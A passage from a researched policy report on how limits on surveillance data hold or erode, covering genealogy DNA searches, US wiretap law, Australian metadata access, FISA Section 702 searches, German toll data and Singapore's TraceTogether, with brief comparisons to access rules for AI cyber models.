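The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 678* (2026) proposed another exception, which would let police use genealogy for crimes at least 15 years old when the DNA profile was too poor for the national police database. The Maryland Office of the Public Defender's *Position on Proposed Legislation* (2026) warned that poor profiles could match many innocent people. The concern is reasonable, though the office did not mention the 15-year condition. The legislature's record shows no progress after a hearing in March.

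### Solved murders and broken promises

Genetic genealogy has helped solve more than 1,000 cases, according to *Forensic investigative genetic*, a review from the Policing Project at New York University. Many had been unsolved for years. Each arrest can give a family an answer and may prevent another attack. By comparison, database members whose profiles turn up in a search may never notice, and most will never hear from the police.

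But these successes do not show that police needed to break the rules, since many cases relied on databases that allowed police searches. Almost all the prosecutors, police, defence lawyers and genealogists whom the Policing Project consulted supported limiting searches to people who had opted in. Moore herself warned colleagues that "if we lose public trust, we will lose this tool".

The Golden State Killer and Idaho cases are the best arguments on the other side, because in both the breakthrough apparently came from a database that police were not supposed to search. But MyHeritage's current terms allow police searches under a court order, so the FBI could have asked a judge before searching in the Idaho case. The judge might have refused, and the company might have fought the order, as Ancestry did with its subpoenas, but someone other than the investigators would have decided whether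 solving four murders justified breaking a promise to millions of people.

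## Wiretaps and phone records: limits set by lists of crimes and agencies

Prosecutors in Idaho could use what the FBI found by breaking MyHeritage's terms, but American police who tap a phone illegally can lose their evidence, because Congress wrote that penalty into the Wiretap Act of 1968, also known as Title III. The act also allows wiretaps only for crimes on a list. Australia's 2015 law on stored phone records used a list of agencies instead. Neither list has worked well as a limit. Congress has lengthened the American one many times, and dozens of Australian bodies obtained records without being on theirs.

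### Wiretapping before 1968

Officials had already tried to limit wiretaps by policy alone. In 1931 the US Justice Department let federal agents tap phones to catch organised bootleggers, and by December it had extended the policy to other serious crimes in "exceptional cases". In the late 1930s the Supreme Court ruled that a 1934 law barred federal agents from intercepting calls and that courts could not admit the evidence. The department then decided that the law banned only disclosing what agents heard, so agents could keep listening for intelligence purposes. Federal wiretaps rose from six in 1940 to 517 in 1944. This history is traced in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'* by Granick, Toomey and colleagues (2019), most of whom work for civil liberties groups.

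By 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wanted to outlaw wiretaps except for national security, while many police and prosecutors considered them essential for fighting organised crime. Congress compromised by allowing them under strict conditions.

### The conditions in the Wiretap Act

The U.S. Congress, in the *Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968*, made unauthorised wiretapping a crime with a sentence of up to five years. It let police tap phones if they met these requirements:

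1. The case had to involve a crime on the list, such as espionage, kidnapping or drug dealing.
2. A judge had to approve each tap in advance. In federal cases, a senior Justice Department official had to approve the application first. The judge needed good reason to believe that someone was committing a listed crime and that the tap would pick up conversations about it.
3. Ordinary methods of investigation had to have failed, or to look too dangerous or unlikely to work.
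4. An order could last no more than 30 days, and the judge had to make the same findings again to extend it.
5. Courts could not admit what police learned from an unlawful tap, or any evidence that followed from it.
6. Judges and prosecutors had to report every order, and the federal courts publish the totals each year.

Police also had to avoid recording irrelevant conversations and normally had to tell their targets about the tap afterwards. States could pass similar laws for their own police. The act left foreign intelligence collection to the president, and Congress later regulated it separately.

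### How the list grew

Granick and colleagues count 24 categories of crime on the original list, nearly all connected with national security or organised crime. That list is hard to compare exactly with today's, because one entry can cover a whole chapter of the criminal code. But its longest paragraph listed 13 sections of the code in 1968 and lists 89 in the current U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*.

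Congress has amended the list through 34 laws, though some only tidied the wording. Many of the additions to the 1968 list are easy to defend, such as chemical weapons and the sexual exploitation of children. Others, such as false statements in passport applications and theft of medical products, have little to do with the Mafia. As with the British DNA database, each addition looked small compared with what the law already allowed.

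A change in 1986 probably weakened the list more than adding any new crime to it did. Congress extended the act to electronic communications such as email, but let federal police intercept them when investigating any federal felony, broadly any crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Any government lawyer handling federal cases can authorise an application to intercept them. Phone taps still need a senior official's approval, although Congress has extended the power to approve them to more junior officials since 1968.

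### How courts loosened the other conditions

The act still requires investigators to try other methods first, but judges have not applied this requirement strictly. Granick and colleagues call it "more of an opportunity for reflection than an actual limitation". One federal appeals court held that wiretaps "do not have to be used only as a last resort". Other courts ask only that investigators seriously consider the alternatives and explain why they would not work.

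Courts have also weakened the exclusion of evidence. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that only breaches of the act's central requirements justify excluding evidence. In a 1978 case, agents had intercepted virtually all of a suspect's calls, though only 40% concerned the crime, and the court still let prosecutors use them. Some appeals courts now accept unlawful wiretap evidence if officers acted in good faith, while others hold that the act does not allow this exception.

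For emails and text messages, the act gives defendants no right to exclude evidence. Congress left this right out in 1986 after discussions with the Justice Department. Defendants can still argue that police violated the Fourth Amendment, but the Idaho case shows how difficult that can be.

Even in its weaker form, the rule gives police a reason to comply that the FBI lacked when it searched MyHeritage. It is hard to tell how strong that reason is, because Granick and colleagues found no research on how often judges exclude wiretap evidence. U.S. Courts' *The Wiretap Report*, a presentation about the yearly count, notes that the count does not summarise how often defendants ask judges to exclude it. Officers have little else to fear, because good faith is a complete defence against a lawsuit or prosecution. Officials seem to face prosecution only in blatant cases, such as when a prosecutor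 forged wiretap orders to spy on a love interest.

People also can't challenge a tap they don't know about. In one series of California wiretaps, police intercepted the communications of 1,739 people and had notified 345 of them by the time of a 2018 report.

The 30-day limit is still in the statute, and the average order in 2025 still lasted 30 days. But judges can renew an order repeatedly. One wiretap in Monroe County, New York, was extended 26 times and ran for 733 days before ending in 2023, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2023*.

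### Orders and refusals since 1968

*Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table by the American privacy group EPIC, covers the official counts up to 2018. The table below combines EPIC's counts for some of those years with figures from Granick and colleagues and from later reports, ending with U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| Year | Orders | Most common main crime | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
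| 1969 | 301 | Gambling | 34% |
| 1977 | 626 | Gambling | 42% |
| 1997 | 1,186 | Drugs | 73% |
| 2007 | 2,208 | Drugs | 81% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | Drugs | 79% |
| 2017 | 3,813 | Drugs | 53% |
| 2022 | 2,406 | Drugs | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | Drugs | 50% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | Drugs | 49% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | Drugs | 51% |

Drug cases may still make up a larger share of wiretap applications than the recent figures suggest. In 2025, drug cases and "other offences", a group that includes drug-related ones, together made up 83% of applications. Congress listed drug dealing from the start, so police did not need a longer list to make it the main use of wiretaps.

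Judges almost never refuse an application. From 1968 to 2018 they granted 73,006 and refused 44, or about 0.06%. This rate is as hard to interpret as the approval rate for Maryland's genealogy searches. Strong applications are a more believable explanation here, though, because senior officials can stop weak ones before a judge sees them. But with so few refusals, the judges' decisions can't explain much of the rise and fall in the number of orders.

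Each order also exposes more than it used to. The average tap picked up 658 communications in 1977 and 5,989 in 2017, partly because people now send so many short messages. The incriminating share fell from 40% to 20%.

The public count is useful but incomplete. In 2025 prosecutors had filed no matching report for 329 of the 1,735 orders, and the courts leave out reports that fail their quality checks. Official figures for past years can also change. EPIC lists 3,576 orders for 2013, but the courts' 2023 report gives 5,127, so the peak may have come before 2015. Granick and colleagues cite a more serious discrepancy. Four large phone companies said they had carried out three times as many wiretaps as the courts reported for the whole country. Orders that cover several phones might explain some of the difference.

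### Did cost keep wiretaps rare?

Granick and colleagues conclude that the act made wiretapping normal and failed to restrain it. That fairly describes the list and the courts, but 1,735 orders is still few for a country of more than 300 million people.

One explanation is that the cost of each tap kept the number of taps down even as Congress kept adding crimes to the list. Police have to prepare a sworn application, get it approved and pay people to monitor the calls. The average tap cost $41,119 in 2013, according to the official report quoted in Drug War Facts' *Average Cost of Wiretaps in the US, 2013*, and $92,963 in 2025. That increase is well above inflation, and the number of orders fell by more than half over the same period.

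The yearly figures fit this explanation less well. The average cost fell from $101,837 in U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2022* to $80,730 in the *Wiretap Report 2024*, yet police obtained slightly fewer orders. The averages are also unreliable, because enormous costs reported from one New York county pushed the 2023 average to $1.7 million.

The 24% fall in 2025 has more specific causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 741 fewer wiretaps than the year before, more than the whole national decline of 562. It attributed the drop to having cleared a backlog in 2024. Homeland Security investigators also reported far fewer, and cited government shutdowns, staff losses and changed priorities.

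Encryption is another likely cause of the longer decline, because it makes a tap less useful. Police reported no encrypted wiretaps in 2007, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2007*. In 2025 they could not read the messages in 486 cases, equal to 28% of all orders.

Police may also have switched to stored records, which are easier to get. Connolly (2018) describes the levels of permission in US law, from the "super-warrant" needed for a wiretap down through ordinary warrants and court orders to subpoenas. Police can often get old emails with an ordinary warrant and basic customer details with a subpoena. Unlike with a wiretap, they do not have to show that other methods failed, and nobody has to listen live. Phones now hold years of messages and location data, so these records may reveal more than a month of wiretapped calls would.

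Wiretaps declined as people began to use smartphones for more of their daily lives, which is consistent with police replacing wiretaps with requests for stored records. But the Wiretap Reports do not count those requests, so they cannot show whether this happened. According to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), they also omit most pen registers, which are devices that record the numbers someone dials. The decline in wiretaps is therefore weak evidence that police are monitoring fewer people.

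Cost probably explains why wiretaps never became routine for most of the crimes on the list. Encryption and stored records seem at least as important in explaining the decline since the mid-2010s. Either way, police have to do substantial new work for each order. That restraint is missing for vetted users of OpenAI's or Anthropic's cyber models, who generally apply once and can then make many requests.

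### Interception built into the network

By the early 1990s the FBI feared that digital and mobile networks would make wiretaps technically impossible. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance* describes it as one of the updates to Title III. CALEA requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to police who have legal authority. It gave police no new right to listen to calls.

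Congress exempted "information services", which covered much of the internet. But in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet call services that connect to the ordinary phone network. It reasoned that these services had replaced a substantial part of the old phone service. The commission did this by reinterpreting the law, which Congress had not changed, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year.

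Others can also exploit such a system. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency announced that hackers linked to the Chinese state, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several phone companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that police had requested under court orders, which could have shown China which suspects American investigators were watching.

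It is less clear how much of the theft went through the interception systems. But the list of crimes and the exclusion of evidence restrict only authorised users. They had no effect on the hackers, who didn't need a judge's approval or a conviction, just as GEDmatch's rules had no effect on the people who hacked it.

### Australia's list of agencies

A 2015 Australian law made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for two years. These records, known as metadata, can show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The government named 22 law enforcement agencies that could obtain them, according to Communications Alliance's *Government Must Support Security Committee Recommendations and Repair the Data Retention Regime*.

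Bodies that were not on the 2015 list used an older law to get phone records. Section 280(1)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 1997 allows companies to disclose customer information when another law requires or authorises it, so an organisation with its own legal power to demand information could ask a phone company for records. InnovationAus reports that the Communications Alliance, which represents the industry, revealed in 2018 that local councils were among more than 80 agencies making such requests. Information Age's *Government acts to finally reform metadata regime* also names a taxi commission and the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* gives a later count of more than 100.

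Parliament had restricted one route to the records but left an older one open, so these bodies could get records without breaking the 2015 law or persuading Parliament to add them to the list. The new duty to keep data also made the older route more valuable, because there were more records to find.

In October 2020 Parliament's intelligence and security committee recommended repealing section 280(1)(b). Hastie (2020), the committee's chair, quoted its finding that many agencies could obtain retained records after the two-year storage period if a company still had them. Prompt deletion would have prevented that later access, much as Britain's destruction of DNA samples ruled out new tests on them. The committee left the two-year period unchanged, according to Parliament of Australia's *Mandatory data retention improvements recommended*.

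The government did not respond until February 2023, after an election had brought another party to power. In *Government commits to significant metadata reform*, Attorney-General Dreyfus (2023) announced that the government would act on the committee's recommendations. InnovationAus reported that the government had accepted the repeal "in principle" and planned to replace the provision with a narrower one. The government still had to write the legislation, about five years after the industry had revealed the councils' requests. It is unclear whether Parliament has since passed the repeal.

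## Section 702: searching intercepted messages for Americans

American police need a judge's order to tap a phone under the Wiretap Act. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has let US intelligence agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual order for each one. The agencies may not target Americans this way, but they collect many Americans' messages, and the FBI can search these messages for an American by name. It ran almost three million such searches in 2021 and about 7,400 in 2025. The law lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues.

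### How Americans' messages get into the database

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the kinds of intelligence they want, along with rules for collecting, keeping and searching it. Analysts choose the individual targets, which do not need the court's approval, and enter the phone numbers or email addresses each target uses. American phone, email and cloud companies then have to hand over the target's messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before.

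If a target emails someone in Ohio, the agencies get that email too. They call this incidental collection. The FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to its full national security investigations. In 2025 those were about 3% of all targets, or roughly 10,600.

FBI staff can search these messages for an American's name, phone number or email address. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid picking up other material. Until 2024 they could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

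The ban on targeting Americans does not restrict these searches, because a search does not target anyone new. ODNI correctly stresses that searches collect no additional data, but an agent without enough evidence to wiretap an American can still use a search to read whatever that person wrote to a foreign target. The law strictly limited whose messages the agencies could set out to collect, but for years the FBI applied much looser rules to how its staff used those messages.

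### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

Justice Department lawyers who audited the FBI's searches found few serious problems at first but many more from about 2016, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Some staff were using the database for general background checks, without any particular reason to think it held intelligence about the person being checked.

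In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff applied them, violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) required staff to record why they were searching for an American, but the FBI did not, so auditors often could not tell why the FBI had run a search.

The FBI began requiring reasons for searches in 2019, but the misuse continued. In 2020 and 2021 auditors found improper searches for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In each case the searcher lacked specific facts suggesting that the database held foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

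Many other improper searches were accidents. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so people who meant to check ordinary FBI files also searched intercepted messages. The FBI chose this default so that staff would not miss a threat.

In 2018, Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made purely for evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several breaches of the rule. When the department told the court that the FBI had made no crime-only searches for Americans in three months, the court replied that this "strains credulity". It also called the FBI's reading of its general search standard "unreasonably lenient". The FBI was doing much more than the wording of the rules allowed, and only repeated audits revealed this.

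### Six years of search counts

ODNI's figures run from December to November:

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

These are counts of search terms, not people. One person's name, passport number and two email addresses count as four terms. The FBI originally counted every repeat of a search, but since the report for 2022 it has counted each term only once per year, however often its staff use it. The table applies the newer method throughout, so the change in method does not explain the fall.

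The 2021 figure is also misleading because when FBI staff run many searches together as a batch, the system counts them all as searches for Americans if any one of them concerns an American. Most of the increase in 2021 came from batches in a single investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. 2020 is therefore a fairer starting point, and the number still fell by 99% from 2020 to 2025.

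The official count may also have missed many searches for Americans. Auditors found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches in 2021, and in over 90% of them staff had failed to mark that the search was for an American.

### The changes to the search system

The FBI, usually under pressure from the court or the Justice Department, made most of the changes before Congress required them:

- **June and August 2021:** The two main search systems stopped including Section 702 data unless the user asked for it.
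- **June 2021:** An FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches in advance. In September 2023 the FBI extended this to all batches.
- **Autumn 2021:** Staff had to explain each search for an American in their own words, where previously they could pick a reason from a menu. From September 2023 they had to do this before searching, not just before opening the results.
- **March 2022:** The deputy director had to approve searches for public officials, political candidates and journalists.
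- **June 2023:** Staff who repeatedly made careless searches could lose their access, and the FBI would refer reckless or deliberate misuse for internal investigation.
- **April 2024:** Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American. The FBI lets only lawyers do this.

Nobody has measured how much each change contributed to the fall. The steepest drop came in late 2021, soon after the FBI changed the default and introduced approval for large batches. The new default was probably the most useful change, since it eliminated unintended searches and burdened investigators very little. OpenAI's Daybreak access is also off by default.

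Searches fell by 90% in 2024, but the number must have dropped sharply before that year's approval rule took effect on 20 April. At the 2023 rate, staff would have made about 22,000 searches by that date, four times the total for the whole of 2024. The discipline rules and tighter controls of 2023 are more likely causes than the approval rule, along with the FBI's decision in September 2023 to remove FISA data from a system that searched many databases at once.

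Paperwork and fear may also have contributed. FBI employees told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues talked about "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for an improper search. None of those interviewed said they were personally reluctant to search, but several officials worried that the FBI was now missing threats. The concern is plausible, though only 28% of the 2025 searches returned any Section 702 data, according to an FBI letter cited in The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans' data last year* (2026).

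The remaining searches also seem to be much better justified. In the year after the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found 127 that broke the rules. Many involved typing errors or missing approvals, and the searcher lacked a sufficient factual basis in only 18. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' judgments without checking individual searches. But the lawyers work outside the FBI and had previously reported tens of thousands of violations, so their findings are fairly good evidence of improvement.

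### Searches that nobody counted

The official count covers only what the FBI records as a search. During the inspector general's review, the Justice Department found that an advanced filtering tool in the FBI's main system had generated searches that the FBI did not track. The number of resulting violations is not public.

Other tools may have done the same. The surveillance court reviews the agencies' compliance when it renews the programme each year, but its opinion of 17 March 2026 is classified, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

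Such tools probably did not replace most of the lost searches. Much of the earlier total came from huge batches and from searches that included the data by default, and someone filtering results on a screen would not reproduce that volume. But the recent totals are so low that a few thousand untracked searches could double them. The 99% fall is therefore probably roughly right, but the rise from 5,518 to 7,413 is weak evidence that the FBI is searching more.

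### What Congress changed in 2024

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. House leaders had wanted five years but shortened the extension to win over Republican opponents. Many members also wanted to require a warrant for searches for Americans, but the final law did not include that requirement.

The act put most of the FBI's own reforms into law and banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions. One exception covers material that prosecutors may have to disclose to a defendant. The FBI made 113 searches for Americans under this exception in 2024 and 1,081 in 2025. ODNI says the number depends on which cases are in court, so the increase does not necessarily mean the exception is a loophole, but it is the part of the ban most worth watching.

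The act also expanded the programme. Previously, the government could compel companies such as phone networks and email providers to help. It can now also compel "any other service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Under that wording, a firm that maintains servers in a data centre could have to help even if it never handles anyone's email.

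Congress also added a purpose by including the international drug trade in the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025, the court rejected the government's first application to use this power because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans' information explicitly enough. It approved a revised version in April. Only those two agencies may collect messages for this purpose, so the FBI does not receive them.

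Some of the new protections depend heavily on who applies them. The act bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches, but the deputy director has to approve the most sensitive ones. Dan Bongino, who took that job in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee. The FBI told the inspector general that Bongino still held a career position, because the director is its only political appointee. The inspector general found no violation of the ban, but the FBI's interpretation makes the ban a weak protection against political influence.

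### Should the FBI need a warrant?

In January 2025 a federal court in Brooklyn unsealed its ruling in *United States v. Hasbajrami*. The FBI had no warrant when it searched Section 702 data for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a defendant in a terrorism case, and Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that the searches violated the Fourth Amendment. But she did not exclude the evidence, because the agents had acted in good faith. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the FBI still approves its searches internally.

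The agencies argue that a search only helps them find what they have already collected lawfully. It can reveal that foreign hackers are attacking an American company, or clear someone who shares a name with a terrorist. In 2025 the FBI used an estimated 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned. A warrant would be hard to get in such cases, because the victim of a hack is not suspected of anything. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) also reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure strongly supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it does not show how often warrantless searches for Americans produce anything important.

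Critics reply that the government should need a judge's approval to read Americans' private messages, even when a foreigner was on the other end. McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, points out that the programme routinely collects Americans' emails and calls. In November 2026 more than 25 civil society groups demanded a court order before any search of Americans' private communications. They also want to stop agencies from buying personal data from commercial brokers, which would let agencies avoid the court-order requirement.

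The fall in searches has made a warrant rule workable, which it would not have been at three million searches a year. If the FBI could search freely but needed a warrant to read the results, about 2,100 search terms would have required one in 2025, slightly more than the number of ordinary wiretap orders that year. This would still be a lot of work for the surveillance court, which has 11 judges and issued 278 individual orders in 2025. The FBI would also need exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent.

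A warrant rule would protect only Americans, though. The programme is designed to collect mainly foreigners' messages, and the agencies could still search those without a judge's approval.

### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. The House rejected both that and a five-year renewal, and Congress then extended the law to 30 April, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. On 29 April the House passed a three-year bill by 235 votes to 191. The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required more written explanations from the FBI, but did not require warrants. It also came with an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate's leader said had no chance of passing there.

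Congress extended Section 702 to 12 June to give itself more time. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime supporter of a warrant rule, backed the extension in return for a request from the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee that the government publish the court's March opinion within 15 days. The government had not published it by early December.

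In June the Senate failed to advance another extension, and the House then voted 218 to 198 against a three-week one. Privacy was one reason, but CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that an uproar over Bill Pulte, Trump's pick for acting director of national intelligence, was also endangering the vote.

The law lapsed at the end of 12 June, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until their own expiry dates. In March, a month before the law's original deadline, the court had reportedly approved another year of collection. Companies still have to hand over messages, and the court can punish those that refuse. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

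After that, without a new law, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target and evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. They had only about 606 targets under such orders in 2025, so the number of people and groups they could target would fall drastically. The administration might still find another way to collect the intelligence. In June two senior Republican senators asked it to identify alternatives and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

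### Did expiry dates restrain the programme?

Section 702's expiry dates gave critics bargaining power they lacked with Eurodac or the Wiretap Act, where powers stayed in force unless lawmakers acted to change them. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without substantive changes, but in 2018 and 2024 critics won new restrictions on searches. The FBI introduced its discipline rules six months before the law was due to expire at the end of 2023, and the coming debate over renewal may have encouraged it to do so.

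But the largest fall in searches followed the changes of 2021, more than two years before that deadline. Audits, court criticism and Justice Department orders led to those changes. Each renewal bill also gave the programme's supporters a chance to expand it, as they did in 2024 by widening the definition of providers and adding the new power over drug trafficking. On balance, the deadlines helped to tighten the rules for searching, but collection kept growing.

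The 2024 law also required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American, but only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. The department can continue the audits voluntarily, as the inspector general recommended. The FBI's internal audit office is a poor substitute, because it has never been fully staffed and was due to lose its contract auditors in 2026. If the department's audits stopped while the searches continued, a return to the old habits would be much harder to detect.

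In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2023 Congress attached a short extension to that year's bill. The civil society groups object that this would avoid a proper debate and a separate vote, which an expiry date is mainly supposed to guarantee. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

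## Limits under pressure: German toll records, contact tracing and US tax files

Section 702 always let the FBI search for Americans under some conditions. Germany's lorry toll law has no such exception for police, and politicians who wanted one have failed to add it for more than twenty years. Singapore's assurance that it would use Covid contact records only to fight the virus lasted less than ten months. In the United States, a 1976 law still protects tax records, but the tax authority gave immigration officers 47,289 addresses before a judge stopped it.

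### Germany's ban on seizing toll data

Germany has charged heavy lorries for using its motorways since 2005. Most carry a device that works out the route by satellite and reports it to Toll Collect, the company that runs the system for the federal government. Cameras above the road photograph vehicles to catch those that have not paid. The data include number plates, places and times, so investigators could use them to reconstruct a lorry's movements.

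The first version of the toll act said that officials could use the data "exclusively" for collecting the toll and checking payment. But in August 2003, before the toll had started, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data in a case about a stolen container lorry. The court read the ban on other uses narrowly, in light of the rules on phone records in the code of criminal procedure.

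The federal data protection commissioner suggested closing the gap, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence to the act: "Transmission, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions is impermissible." Like OpenAI when it rewrote its ban on military use, lawmakers called their change a clarification, but theirs made the limit stricter.

The added sentence matters because other laws give investigators general powers to demand information. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), an analysis by the German parliament's research service, found that without that sentence, the general data protection act would have allowed toll data to be shared to prosecute crimes and even minor regulatory offences. Australia left a similar gap in its phone records law, and more than 80 agencies used it.

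### Killings that tested the ban

In 2005 a lorry driver killed someone with his vehicle, and prosecutors could not use the toll data to investigate. The research service considered whether this ban was constitutional, since the state has a duty to prosecute serious crime. It thought a problem could arise if toll data were the only way to solve a murder, but saw too little evidence of that in this case. It added that courts may not interpret a law against its clear wording and purpose. Police therefore could not expect another court to follow the Gummersbach court, and would need parliament to change the act.

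The federal interior ministry worked on a bill to lift the limit. The Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the data not be used for anything else. Demands for access also followed the murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl in Kassel, according to the group's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, but parliament kept the ban on other uses.

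The best case for an exception came in 2017, when police were looking for the killer of a jogger in Endingen, Germany, and a student in Kufstein, Austria. Austria gave them more than 50,000 toll records from Kufstein. German police could not have got such records from Toll Collect. The weapon used in Kufstein was linked to a particular make of lorry, and together these clues led to a lorry driver, as stol.it's *3 Jahre nach Mord in Kufstein* reported. A German court later convicted him of the Endingen murder.

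Thomas Strobl, the interior minister of Baden-Württemberg, where Endingen is, said that data protection must not become an accomplice to such crimes. The state's justice minister, Guido Wolf, proposed a narrow exception for the most serious crimes, with a judge's approval. Herbert Mertin, the justice minister of neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate, replied that when the toll began "it was sworn that the data would only be used for billing purposes" (DW, *Traceable on the autobahn?*, 2017). Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner also pointed to the government's assurance (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Für eine offene und sachliche Debatte zum Datenschutz*, 2017).

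Wolf faced several obstacles. State ministers cannot amend a federal act, and they disagreed about whether it should be amended. When parliament forces people to hand over personal data, Germany's Constitutional Court requires it to define the purpose precisely, so supporters of an exception also had to defend it on constitutional grounds. The promise probably helped opponents too, by giving them an argument that anyone could understand.

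Some murders may stay unsolved because of the ban. Wolf's exception was also modest, and stricter than Eurodac's, which never required a judge. But lawmakers can widen a narrow exception later, as they did with Eurodac's. With no exception in place, supporters of police access have to persuade lawmakers each time that police should have any access at all.

### Is the toll ban still in force?

The ban still appears to be in force in 2026. Parliament replaced the original toll act in 2011 but kept the ban. The most recent amendments, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), change other parts of the sections containing the ban and give police no access. In *Data protection*, Toll Collect tells customers that passing the data to third parties is "strictly prohibited by law".

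The toll system has grown, however. The toll originally applied to lorries of at least 12 tonnes on motorways, and now covers those over 3.5 tonnes on all major federal roads. A 2021 bill in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, addressed the use of toll data for statistics and as evidence in cases about unpaid tolls. A 2023 bill proposed allowing the use of pseudonymised data, in which codes replace customers' identifying details. Toll Collect now uses such data to improve traffic flow and road safety, but releases only anonymous results.

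The 2025 amendments let toll inspectors read more from a lorry's device. From a satellite device, for example, they can read each change in operating state over the previous ten hours, with its time and place. This drift in purposes and contents is mild, since most of the changes serve road transport and parliament made them openly. The ban overrides other laws, but parliament can still change the toll act.

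Deletion supports the ban. When a camera photographs a vehicle that does not have to pay, the system deletes the picture within fractions of a second without reading the number plate, according to Toll Collect's *Data protection & security*. The company's bills also show only when each stretch of a journey began, so nobody can use them to prove a driver was speeding. If parliament gave police access to the toll data, they would find a great deal about lorries but almost nothing about ordinary cars.

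### Singapore's promise about TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid. It was a phone app, and later also a small token, that exchanged Bluetooth codes with nearby devices and stored the codes it received. If a user tested positive, they uploaded those codes to the health ministry, which could turn them back into phone numbers. The government promised to use the data only to contain the virus. By January 2021 more than three-quarters of residents were taking part.

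On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including this. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of TraceTogether, said the next day in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*. He added that the same code applied to bank and phone records, and that police had to get the data by requiring someone to produce their phone or token.

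The South China Morning Post reported that police had already accessed the data to investigate a murder in May 2020. That was about two months after the launch.

Singapore's government admitted its error on 8 January and promised a law (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). Parliament passed it on 2 February. The law gave investigators access to contact tracing data for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking (Bloomberg News, *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes*, 2021). Only parliament could add to the list. Within those categories, police could take data from anyone, not just suspects. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) explained that police would often approach witnesses first, to avoid alerting the suspect.

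The new law was stricter than the Criminal Procedure Code, which had no such list, but much looser than the promise. Ministers could therefore present it as a new protection, even though it gave people who had already joined less protection than the original terms.

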